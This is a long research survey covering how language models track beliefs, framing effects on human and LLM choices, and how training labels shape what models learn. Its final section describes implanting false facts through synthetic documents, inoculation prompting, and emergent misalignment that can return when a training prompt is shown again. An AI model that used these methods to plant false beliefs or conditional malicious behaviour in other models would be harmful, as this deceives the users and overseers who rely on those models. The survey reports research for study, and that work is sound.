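Stated and inferred beliefs seem to use the same slot. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind controlled the other at 74 to 97 percent of its normal strength. Control was less even in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the subspace for stated beliefs controlled inferred ones at only 47 percent. Steele and colleagues propose that inferred beliefs reach the slot through a visibility lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues found. But the 99 percent figure comes from changing the text, and Steele's team did not locate the lookback inside their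 models.

The behavior appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed the test with Carol, either favoring the last color or answering unreliably. Three models with 7 billion parameters passed it regardless of the order of events. Only Qwen was tested at both sizes, so the other comparisons mix the effect of size with differences in training.

Some of this jump reflects how the researchers asked the question. After four solved examples, Qwen2.5-3B scored 87 percent on the test with Carol, and its answers did not depend on the order. When a text gave both Anna's belief and the real color, examples raised the base 7B model to 95 percent, but the 3B model started answering by the order of the clauses. The smaller model could therefore infer a belief from what someone saw, but it had trouble keeping a belief separate from a conflicting fact.

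### Mental spaces

In Fauconnier's theory, phrases such as "in the portrait", "Alice believes", "yesterday" and "if things were different" each open a mental space, a partial description of a situation in which things are linked to their counterparts outside it. This explains why "In the portrait, the red flower is purple" is not a contradiction. "Red" describes the real flower, and "purple" describes its counterpart in the portrait.

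Formal semantics analyzes each kind of phrase separately. It uses possible worlds for "if" and treats "yesterday" as changing the time at which a sentence has to be true. It applies its strictest rules to belief, because someone can believe that the mayor is honest without believing that the spy is honest, even if the mayor is the spy. Fauconnier instead explains such examples with general rules for how a description in one mental space can pick out something in another, so belief needs no special treatment in his account.

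In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues tested which theory better describes how a language model works internally. Their texts gave an object one color in reality and another in one of nine contexts. In a typical text, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and a final sentence mentions the cup again without a color. At this last mention, probes of Qwen2.5-3B identified the real color with 96 percent accuracy and the painted color with 94 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

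They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a subspace that selects the color from the alternative context. In Qwen, copying one random direction produced that color 58 percent of the time, which is the baseline for judging the trained directions. Copying one trained direction produced it 88 percent of the time, two 97 percent and four 100 percent.

The main test was whether a subspace trained on one context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", also worked on beliefs, paintings and the past. The index below is 0 if the subspace does no better in a new context than a random subspace, and 1 if it works as well there as in the context it was trained on.

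| Model | Answers changed in its own context (%) | Answers changed in other contexts (%) | Index, with range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 81–85 | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100 | 92 | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100 | 79–84 | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

A random subspace of the same size changed only 28 to 38 percent of answers. A subspace trained on the past also worked for the future, which was not among the original nine contexts. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count an index of at least 0.7 as a shared mechanism. All three averages meet that threshold, but the ranges for Qwen and Falcon3 extend below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well.

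Similar contexts, such as the past and yesterday, also had more similar internal codes. The code for belief was no further from the code for hypotheticals than from the codes for other kinds of context, which Steele and colleagues take as support for Fauconnier's view. But their texts don't test the inferences that make belief special in formal semantics. A model could use the same mechanism to store and select colors in paintings and colors in beliefs, and still wrongly conclude that Anna believes the mayor is a spy.

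If a model uses one subspace for both beliefs and paintings, something else must separate Anna's belief from a painting when a text contains both. Qwen2.5-3B answered about 90 percent of questions correctly when one object had a different color in each of four contexts, so it can tell such contexts apart. Steele and colleagues say it is still unknown whether two such contexts have separate routers.

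### Nested contexts

"Alice used to believe the cup was blue" nests a belief inside a past context. Steele and colleagues tested whether a nested context like this uses the same slot and router as a simpler one, such as Alice's present belief that the cup is red. The slot column shows how well a subspace trained on the color in one context controls the color in the other, and the router column shows the same for the routers.

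| Nested context | Slot transfer (%) | Router transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past belief | 90 | 0 |
| Painting of a photograph | 93 | 0 |
| Photograph of a painting | 89 | 0–2 |
| Painting inside a belief | 97 | 0–2 |

Each nested context shared the slot but had its own router. The finding about routers held in at least two model families for every row.

There is much less evidence on second-order belief. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on what Ben thinks also controlled answers about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, at 90 percent of its normal strength, and the reverse transfer was 100 percent. This suggests that first- and second-order beliefs share a slot, but Steele and colleagues tested this in only one model. Their evidence for a separate second-order router comes from a different model, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, so they haven't shown both halves of the mechanism in the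 same model.

These results also don't show how a model forms a router for a new combination. It might combine a code for "past" with one for "belief", which would help it handle combinations it has rarely seen, or it might have learned a separate code for each common combination. DAS can't distinguish these possibilities because it searches for whatever separates a past belief from a present one, so it tends to find how they differ, not what they share.

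The researchers could not study the mechanism for some combinations of contexts because the models failed on them. With "Alice might believe the cup is blue", models often gave the color Alice actually believed the cup to be, as if "might" did not introduce a new context.

### Does the subspace show the model's own method?

DAS may find a subspace that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can work by activating a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use arbitrarily complex transformations to connect the two.

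Steele and colleagues limit this risk by using only simple linear subspaces, but this doesn't remove it entirely. When Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on networks with random, untrained parameters, it failed on small networks but found subspaces that could steer networks whose internal layer was much larger than the input.

A successful swap can also mislead researchers about what a subspace contains. In a version of the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split it almost perfectly into two parts that only recorded which words were present.

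*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), a newer study, raises doubts about how to interpret large effects. It compares trained subspaces with copying the model's whole state, which involves no training, and proves that the effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In one test on film reviews, the trained direction had three times the effect of the whole state, so the rest of the state must have shifted the answer the other way by about twice the whole state's effect. DAS finds such directions because its usual training rewards larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

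This problem affects the papers to different degrees. Prakash and colleagues got the same results from copying whole states as from copying subspaces, so their main findings don't depend on a trained subspace. Steele and colleagues trained their subspaces to make the desired answer as probable as possible and compared them with random ones, but that comparison can't reveal this kind of excess. Their removal test is less exposed to the problem and shows that OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-7B rely on the belief and reality routers in ordinary runs, but it doesn't cover the mechanism shared by paintings, beliefs and the past.

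### From a mechanism to reliable answers

Most of the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from models with about 3 billion parameters. Steele and colleagues found that models of this size could not reliably separate belief from reality. The belief experiments use models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. All of these experiments use short, fixed sentences, mostly about colors. The lookback experiments include a much larger model, but they use only items that the model answered correctly, so they explain only its correct answers. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, none of the three models could consistently answer questions about who had seen what.

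The router may help explain some familiar failures. Without a phrase like "Anna thinks", the models usually gave the real color. This fits Rivière and colleagues' finding that models were much better at predicting where David would look for the wine when the sentence contained "thinks". The lack of such a phrase might also explain why a model playing Mira repeats what she couldn't hear, since a companion's question about the glove doesn't mention her perspective. Researchers could test this by copying a belief router into a role-playing model just before it answers. If the model then stopped repeating what Mira couldn't hear, it had probably tracked what she knew but not used it.

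A model may report the right color without using it in its reasoning. Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the color the model reported and another to change the person it chose. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Subspace trained to change | Reported color changed (%) | Chosen person changed (%) |
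|---|---|---|
| The color | 100 | 0 |
| The person | 32 | 100 |

With the first subspace, Qwen could call a blue object red and still give it to Anna. This may explain why models that correctly state what Mary knows about the moldy chips fail to predict what she will do. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported color also changed the person 49 percent of the time. Both results come from this one sorting rule, so they may not apply to predicting what people will do.

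## The same facts in different words: framing effects

Most of the experiments so far test whether a model changes its answer when it should, not whether it keeps its answer when only the wording changes. People's answers often change with the wording, even on problems they understand, so we can't conclude much from a model's failures until we compare them with people's.

### The disease problem

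The best-known example is *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), in which students chose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain program | Gamble | Chose the certain program (%) | Chose the gamble (%) |
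|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72 | 28 |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22 | 78 |

On average, 200 people survive under every option, yet support for the certain program was 50 percentage points lower when students read about deaths rather than lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

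Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Readers who see the word "saved" take 600 deaths as the reference point, while those who see "die" take no deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of lives grows with the square root of their number. Saving 200 people for certain then counts as √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 counts as ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so people prefer the certain program. Losing 400 people for certain counts as −√400 = −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3, so they prefer the gamble.

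But the two wordings may not mean quite the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and someone could take it to mean at least 200, which would make the certain program better than the gamble. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the certain program would be worse. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) cites experiments by the psychologist David Mandel in which the effect largely disappeared once he took into account how people read the numbers.

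### What a speaker's wording reveals

A listener may learn something from a speaker's choice between two sentences even if both are true in exactly the same situations. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that psychologists have therefore used the wrong standard of equivalence. Responding differently to two logically equivalent wordings is irrational only if the wordings also have what *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* calls information equivalence, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

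"Half full" and "half empty" do not meet this standard. Sher and McKenzie asked people to pour water from a full cup into an empty one and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People were more likely to set down the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. Speakers follow the same pattern. In another experiment, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83 percent described the result by the number of black rolls if one side of the die was black, but only 36 percent did so if five sides were. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected.

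A doctor who gives a treatment's mortality rate instead of its survival rate may therefore be indicating that it is riskier than usual, and a patient who becomes more cautious is responding to evidence. In general, let C be some fact that matters to the decision. If speakers are more likely to use wording A when C is true, a listener should think C more probable after hearing A than after hearing the alternative, B:

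P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C) implies P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

This is the same kind of inference as working out why Robin would say that the gate is closed.

Sher and McKenzie also tried this on the disease problem. They gave participants full descriptions of both programs, including the numbers saved and the numbers dead, asked which program they preferred, and had them describe the programs to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81 percent described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. Suppose a committee member initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to prefer either program. After hearing "saved", the member should put the probability that the speaker prefers the certain program at 81/(81 + 48), or 63 percent, and after hearing "die", at 19/(19 + 52), or 27 percent.

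Sher and McKenzie don't claim that this explains Tversky and Kahneman's result. Their participants usually described the gamble in terms of both the people saved and the people who would die, while each version of the original problem uses only one. But their argument means that when we test a language model with two wordings, we need to check whether the choice between them gives the model relevant information, as well as whether they are logically equivalent.

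### A vote on who survives

The largest difference between two wordings comes from a voting task. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a choice between options A and B, 20 times for each wording:

- The personal wording tells the model that it will survive if it chooses A, and that it will die if it chooses B and less than half of all people do the same.
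- The group wording tells the model that those who choose B will die if more than half choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than half choose B.

| Family | Chose B, personal wording (%) | Chose B, group wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0 | 100 |
| Llama | 0 | 85 |
| Claude | 0 | 71 |
| GPT | 9 | 71 |
| Qwen | 5 | 71 |
| Gemini | 0 | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 35 |
| All 11 families | 4.3 | 68.8 |

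Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent, but they are equivalent only if the reader assumes that people who choose A survive when A wins. Most readers would assume this, but the group wording never states it, while the personal wording explicitly states that A is safe. The group wording also mentions everyone's survival only with B, although everyone would also survive if everyone chose A. A reader could reasonably conclude that the writer wants people to cooperate by choosing B.

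The 64.5-point shift is larger than the 50-point shift in the disease problem, but part of it may come from these differences in content and emphasis. Wang and Zhang did not give the task to people, so we don't know whether people would shift less.

### Chances of success and chances of failure

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, used wordings that are much closer to equivalent. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss wording gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. The chance of success varied from 20 to 80 percent, and seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

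The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4 percent of cases, but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent. Most changes made the advice more cautious under the loss wording. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 were from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 were from "yes" to "uncertain". GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for GPT-5 and 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

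Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, two answers differed 7.1 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3 percent of the time when it changed.

The wordings are logically equivalent, since the outcome is either positive or not, but they are not equivalent in Sher and McKenzie's sense. A user who mentions the chance of failure is probably more worried about it, so an adviser could sensibly be more cautious. The scenarios also include little information about how bad a failure would be or how much risk the user can accept, so the wording may be one of the few clues available. This defense of responding to the wording is weaker in practice, where a user may just be repeating a figure from a brochure.

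### Questions that suggest an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models go along with an answer that the question suggests. Its benchmark, FramingQA, has texts about law, medicine and finance, with answers set by experts. In one legal example, a customer wants to sue a chain store in small claims court and asks whom to name. The correct category is "courts". Some versions of the question name this category, and others name a wrong one, as in "Is this a consumer question?" Other versions add a premise that supports one of the categories.

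Nine open-weight models chose the right category for a text 55 to 62 percent of the time when the multiple-choice question didn't suggest an answer. They scored 70 to 90 percent when the question suggested the right category and 48 to 62 percent when it suggested a wrong one. The models answered every multiple-choice version correctly for only 1.4 to 35.2 percent of the texts.

On the yes-or-no questions, no model answered every version correctly for even one text. This makes the models look worse than they are, because each text had about 63 such questions. A model that got 95 percent right, with errors falling at random, would answer all of them correctly for only 4 percent of texts. Some of the questions are also ambiguous. When English speakers answer "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?", they can mean either that it is a courts question or that it isn't.

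Many of the versions are different questions rather than rewordings of one, since "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?" have different correct answers. The multiple-choice versions are a fairer test because the correct category stays the same. The asker's suggestion should matter less here than in the advice test, because the model can check it against the whole text. But a dispute with a store could plausibly be a consumer question too, so on borderline texts a model might reasonably give some weight to the asker's view.

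Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini carry out household tasks as a simulated robot. It completed 55 percent of a task on average when the instruction leaned toward the correct interpretation, 52 percent when it leaned toward a wrong one, and 56 percent when it was neutral. The wording had little effect on the average, but the robot fully completed all versions of a task in only 3.7 percent of cases.

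### More, less or equal

The correct answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on the asker's opinion. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 problems in which a model has to compare two people's totals. In a typical problem, Person A spends 8 hours cleaning on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday. Person B also spends 8 hours on Monday, but twice as long on Wednesday and half as long on Saturday. Both totals are 28 hours, so the correct answer is "equal". In other problems, B's total is higher or lower than A's.

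Some prompts added a hint such as "Person A often spends more", and others asked a leading question such as whether Person A spent more. The next table shows how two models did when they had to answer in one word and the hint came at the end. Each cell lists how often the model wrongly chose "more", "less" and "equal", in that order, each as a percentage of the problems where that answer was wrong.

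| Hint about Person A | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69, 27, 0 | 46, 12, 34 |
| "more" | 96, 4, 0 | 25, 46, 13 |
| "less" | 0, 98, 0 | 58, 20, 9 |
| "equal" | 36, 70, 2 | 2, 24, 76 |

Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer with the word used in the prompt. This fits GPT-4o-mini's results for "more" and "less", but not for "equal", which it almost never chose. Claude's errors mostly went the other way. After a hint that A often spends more, it wrongly answered "less" about B far more often than before, as we would expect if it took the hint as true. Shafiei and colleagues noticed part of this reversal in prompts that describe B as, for example, a woman or an Asian person, and suggest that the model's assumptions about such groups may override the hint. But the reversal also appears in the table above, where the prompts don't mention any group.

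Some of the wrong answers may be correct answers to a different question. The labels describe B compared with A, but the sample leading question is about A. If A spent more, a model could correctly answer "more" to that question and still count as wrong. GPT-4o-mini's responses to the hints might involve the same confusion. The "equal" hint avoids this problem because the order of comparison doesn't affect whether two totals are equal. With that hint, Claude's rate of wrong "equal" answers rose from 34 to 76 percent.

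The prompts are not strictly equivalent either, since a hint adds a claim about what A usually does. But the problem states exactly how much each person did, so the correct answer doesn't depend on that claim or on anything the model could infer about the speaker. This is the only one of the four tests to which Sher and McKenzie's argument clearly doesn't apply.

### Do models shift in the same direction as people?

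The direction of a framing effect depends on the task. In the disease problem, people take more risks when they read about losses. When they judge a single operation, reading about deaths makes them more cautious. The advice test resembles the second task, and the loss wording made the models more cautious about the proposed action, as it does people.

There is less agreement on choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested one model, Jev, on an original framing problem and an edited version. On the original, the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by 34 points, as prospect theory predicts. On the edited version, the loss wording lowered it by 11 points. Jev may have learned the usual answers to the original problem, which could explain the difference. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language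 Models* (2026) warns that well-known items like the disease problem may appear in training data.

The model's actual choices hardly changed. On the original problem with the loss wording, it chose the risky option in none of 250 responses when the certain option came first and in 15 of 250 when the risky option came first. A study that recorded only choices would have almost entirely missed the large framing effect in the probabilities.

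The four tests above can't show whether current models are more or less sensitive to wording than people are, because none of them gave people the same task as the models. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger that found moderate framing effects in people, and two 2024 studies that found similar effects in language models. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions sometimes made the effects larger.

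### What reduces the effect

Reasoning before answering helps in several of these tests. In the voting task, responses without visible reasoning chose B 5.4 percent of the time with the personal wording and 81.1 percent with the group wording, a gap of 76 points. With visible reasoning, the figures were 0.3 and 25.4 percent, a gap of 25 points. But the responses with and without visible reasoning may have come from different models, and the percentages count refusals and unusable answers as not choosing B. Even if all 166 such answers to the group wording came with visible reasoning, excluding them would raise B's share from 25.4 to 47 percent, still far below 81 percent.

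*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* reports that Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and found that wording affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. On the comparisons of totals, asking for free-form step-by-step reasoning brought most error rates below 30 percent, but reasoning helped less when the models had to put it in a fixed format. Shafiei and colleagues found that in some of the remaining errors, the models calculated correctly but reused the word from the prompt, as in "Person A spends less money than Person B" when the expected answer was that B spends more.

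Framing still affects reasoning models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can both reason before they answer, changed about a third of their recommendations in the advice test. Zhang and colleagues did not compare different reasoning settings, so we can't tell how much reasoning helped.

Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2 to 22.8 percent. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to 6.7 percent, about the same as the random variation between repeated answers. But stating both probabilities turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, which gives the chance of success and then the chance of failure, so the model no longer has a difference in wording to respond to. This is useful to a company that controls the prompt, but it doesn't make the model any better at recognizing that two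 wordings are equivalent.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, instead have the model produce the alternative wording itself. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite wording, turning a negative question into a positive one or the reverse.
3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently.
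4. It revises its first answer according to the guideline.

The method needs four calls to the model for each question. Lim and colleagues designed it to reduce social bias and tested it on eight models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, it reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92 percent on average. However, they used only questions where the text doesn't contain enough information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is always "unknown". A model that simply became more willing to answer "unknown" would also score well.

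The gain was smaller on another benchmark, which measures how often models give harmful responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between wordings fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. On BBQ questions about disability and race, most of this model's improvement came from asking it to revise its answer, before it saw any alternative wording. On questions about gender, revision alone made the difference larger, and the full method reduced it only from 3.9 to 2.5 points.

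Some of these pairs aren't equivalent. Lim and colleagues treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two wordings of one stereotype, but either claim could be true without the other. If a model responds differently to them, that might reflect a real difference in meaning.

Larger models are generally less sensitive to wording. FramingQA shows this most clearly in the accuracy gap between questions that name the right category and questions that name a wrong one, with no premise added to either. Each cell gives the percentage of correct multiple-choice answers for these two kinds of question.

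| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Change in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 84 / 34 | 67 / 61 | 50 to 6 |
| Mistral (7B, 24B) | 88 / 28 | 74 / 55 | 60 to 19 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | 90 / 29 | 82 / 48 | 60 to 34 |

The larger models did worse when the question named the right category, which suggests that the smaller ones had often been right only because they agreed with the question. These models answered without reasoning first, and even the largest is small by current standards.

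### Framing effects and understanding

A framing effect alone doesn't show that a person or a model fails to understand the problem. Physicians presumably understand that if 200 of 600 people survive, the other 400 die. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* also cites a study that tracked which pieces of information people opened while working on the disease problem. The wording didn't affect which pieces they opened, even when it changed their choice. People can therefore consult the same facts under both wordings and still weigh them differently.

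People make such mistakes even when one option is plainly better. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73 percent, took the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, although adding up the amounts shows that it is better:

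| Pair | 25 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined amounts to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. People could recognize the better option, but most did not do the addition that would have revealed it.

A model's framing effect could have the same cause. To find out, researchers could ask the model whether two wordings describe the same options, and then check whether its choices still differ. A model that recognizes that they do but still chooses differently has a problem like the physicians', while one that can't recognize it has a more basic problem with the meaning. None of the four tests made this comparison.

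The errors on totals are better evidence of a shortcut, because the numbers determine the correct answer and the hints still changed what the models answered. But the models did better with step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that they could often do the arithmetic and relied on the hints mainly when they had to answer in one word.

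## Labels on training texts: false, pretend, requested

A model can take a hint or instruction in a prompt into account because the prompt is still available when it answers. By then, the model no longer has its training texts or any labels that came with them. A model trained on an article headed "The following is false" may later repeat the article's claims without the heading.

### Reading a label and training on it

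Suppose a text reads "The following is false. Bakers set the oven to 450°F for cakes." If a user puts this text in a prompt and asks about baking, attention can combine the two sentences, and the model can answer that 450°F is wrong (the usual temperature is 350°F) without any change to its parameters.

Training on the text does change the parameters, making each token more probable after the ones before it. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the push on that token's score is 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, and one at 0.95 gets 0.05. This calculation doesn't include whether the sentence is true. The heading can affect what the model learns only by changing its predictions and internal activity as it processes the sentences below. Later, the model will use many of the same parameters to answer questions about cakes when the heading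 is absent.

Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt. After fine-tuning, a model can fail even to reverse a relation. For example, it may learn who Anna's mother is but be unable to name that woman's daughter. Lampinen and Chaudhry improved fine-tuning by adding such inferences to the training data. Rejecting a claim because of its heading also takes an inference, which a model may make when the text is in its prompt but not when it is trained on the text.

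### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly a model can come to hold a false claim. Their main method has three steps:

1. They describe in detail a world where the claim is true.
2. A language model writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages.
3. They fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

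The 24 claims ranged from plausible news (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries) to blatant falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law). Slocum and colleagues measured belief in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim when told that it was trained on something false, or when another model argues against it.
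- Internal representation is whether a probe that separates true statements from false ones classifies the claim as true.

The trained models did well on all three for most claims, but were less firm about the blatant falsehoods. A persuasive prompt also got the untrained model to use a claim in related tasks, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. The standard probe classified most claims as true whether they came from training or a prompt, but a stricter probe, used on a smaller model, could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. Part of the signal it detected also marks hypothetical scenarios, so the model may store some implanted claims a little like suppositions.

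In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a clearer difference between reading a false claim and being trained on it in Qwen3-8B. They put a false claim in a marked section of the prompt. When the original model went along with the claim, it almost always named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it presented the claim as its own knowledge only 9 percent of the time. They also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained none. These words rarely appeared in a model trained on documents about the claim.

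Training can also remove this difference. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned one model on documents about some 10,000 claims, with each document's claim placed before it in the marked section. Before this training, the model had treated the section much like a quotation. When the section contained new false claims, the fine-tuned model presented them as its own knowledge 86 percent of the time, and the lens no longer showed signs that the model registered them as false. Under pressure, however, it gave up these claims more easily than models trained on the particular claim did.

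### Disclaimers and pretending

Slocum and colleagues then labeled two kinds of training text as false: documents, and chats in which an assistant repeats the claim.

| Label | Format | Effect on the implanted belief |
|---|---|---|
| The text is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Documents | Weakened for blatant falsehoods only |
| The same, with a summary of the story and the parts that are false | Documents | Weakened for blatant falsehoods only |
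| The content is false | Chats | Weakened for blatant falsehoods only |
| Pretend that this false story is true | Documents | Blocked for blatant falsehoods, partly reduced for others |
| Pretend that this false story is true | Chats | Blocked for all claims |

A more conspicuous label, calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better than the plain disclaimers. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily spotted the disclaimer and recognized the documents as false. The original model also rated many of the unlabeled documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

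Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may not use its ability to judge a text during training, or that it may recognize that the text is false and absorb the content anyway. In either case, a model's answer to a question about a label does not reliably predict the label's effect in training.

They suggest that the instruction to pretend works because training then changes a role-playing part of the model but not the part it uses for sincere answers. They did not look for these parts inside the model. Besides including this instruction, the successful version put the whole false story in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, while the disclaimers in chats came at the start of the user's question or the assistant's answer. A cleaner test would keep the story in the system prompt and remove only the instruction to pretend.

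### Requesting the unwanted trait

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a label that requests the behavior they want a model not to learn. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, half in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated questions, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every Spanish example and nothing before the French ones. When they tested this model without the instruction, it reliably answered in French and never in Spanish. Labeling the French half instead had the opposite effect.

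Taken alone, this result might only mean that the model learned to use French whenever there was no instruction, since all the examples without one were in French. Another experiment rules this out as the full explanation. In it, every training example had the instruction to speak Spanish, and every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. The model later answered in English, often in capitals, although this training included no English answers.

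Tan and colleagues explain that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose the model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.98 with it. Adding the instruction then reduces the push toward Spanish from 0.99 to 0.02. The instruction doesn't cover capitals, so the push toward those stays large.

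If this is right, the instruction should work only when the model already connects it with the trait. To test this, Tan and colleagues first trained a smaller model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice". In the next round of training, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an explicit request for capitals.

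The method is useful because models trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior can start behaving badly in other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples largely prevented this, while the model still learned to write insecure code.

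### Testing the explanation

The request might work simply because it is present in training and absent afterwards. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. After training with no added prompt, the model's answers scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice. Adding requests for malice, drawn from a set of three, during training lowered the score to 31.6. With neutral instructions or random sentences instead, 95 to 97 percent of the malice remained.

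They also found that the requests made the malicious answers easier for the model to predict, as Tan and colleagues' explanation implies. With the requests, the training signal fell close to zero along the internal direction associated with malice. But the requests still protected the model when the researchers removed that part of the signal, so the drop can't fully explain the protection.

Requests fail when the model can't or won't comply. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried requests on a cipher the model had never learned, on hate speech it refused to write, and on a base model that didn't reliably follow instructions. Requests were among the least effective methods. They had more success with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to produce the requested trait, which they attached during the main training and then removed.

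An adapter also makes the unwanted trait easier to predict, but it contains no wording for the model to recognize, so its success is good evidence for the explanation based on surprise. The adapter could still act as a cue, because it changes the model's internal activity and the model might learn to depend on that change.

### Traits that return

Requesting a trait during training often makes it conditional instead of preventing the model from learning it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models showed emergent misalignment in 1.2 percent of answers with an empty system prompt and 48.1 percent with the training prompt.

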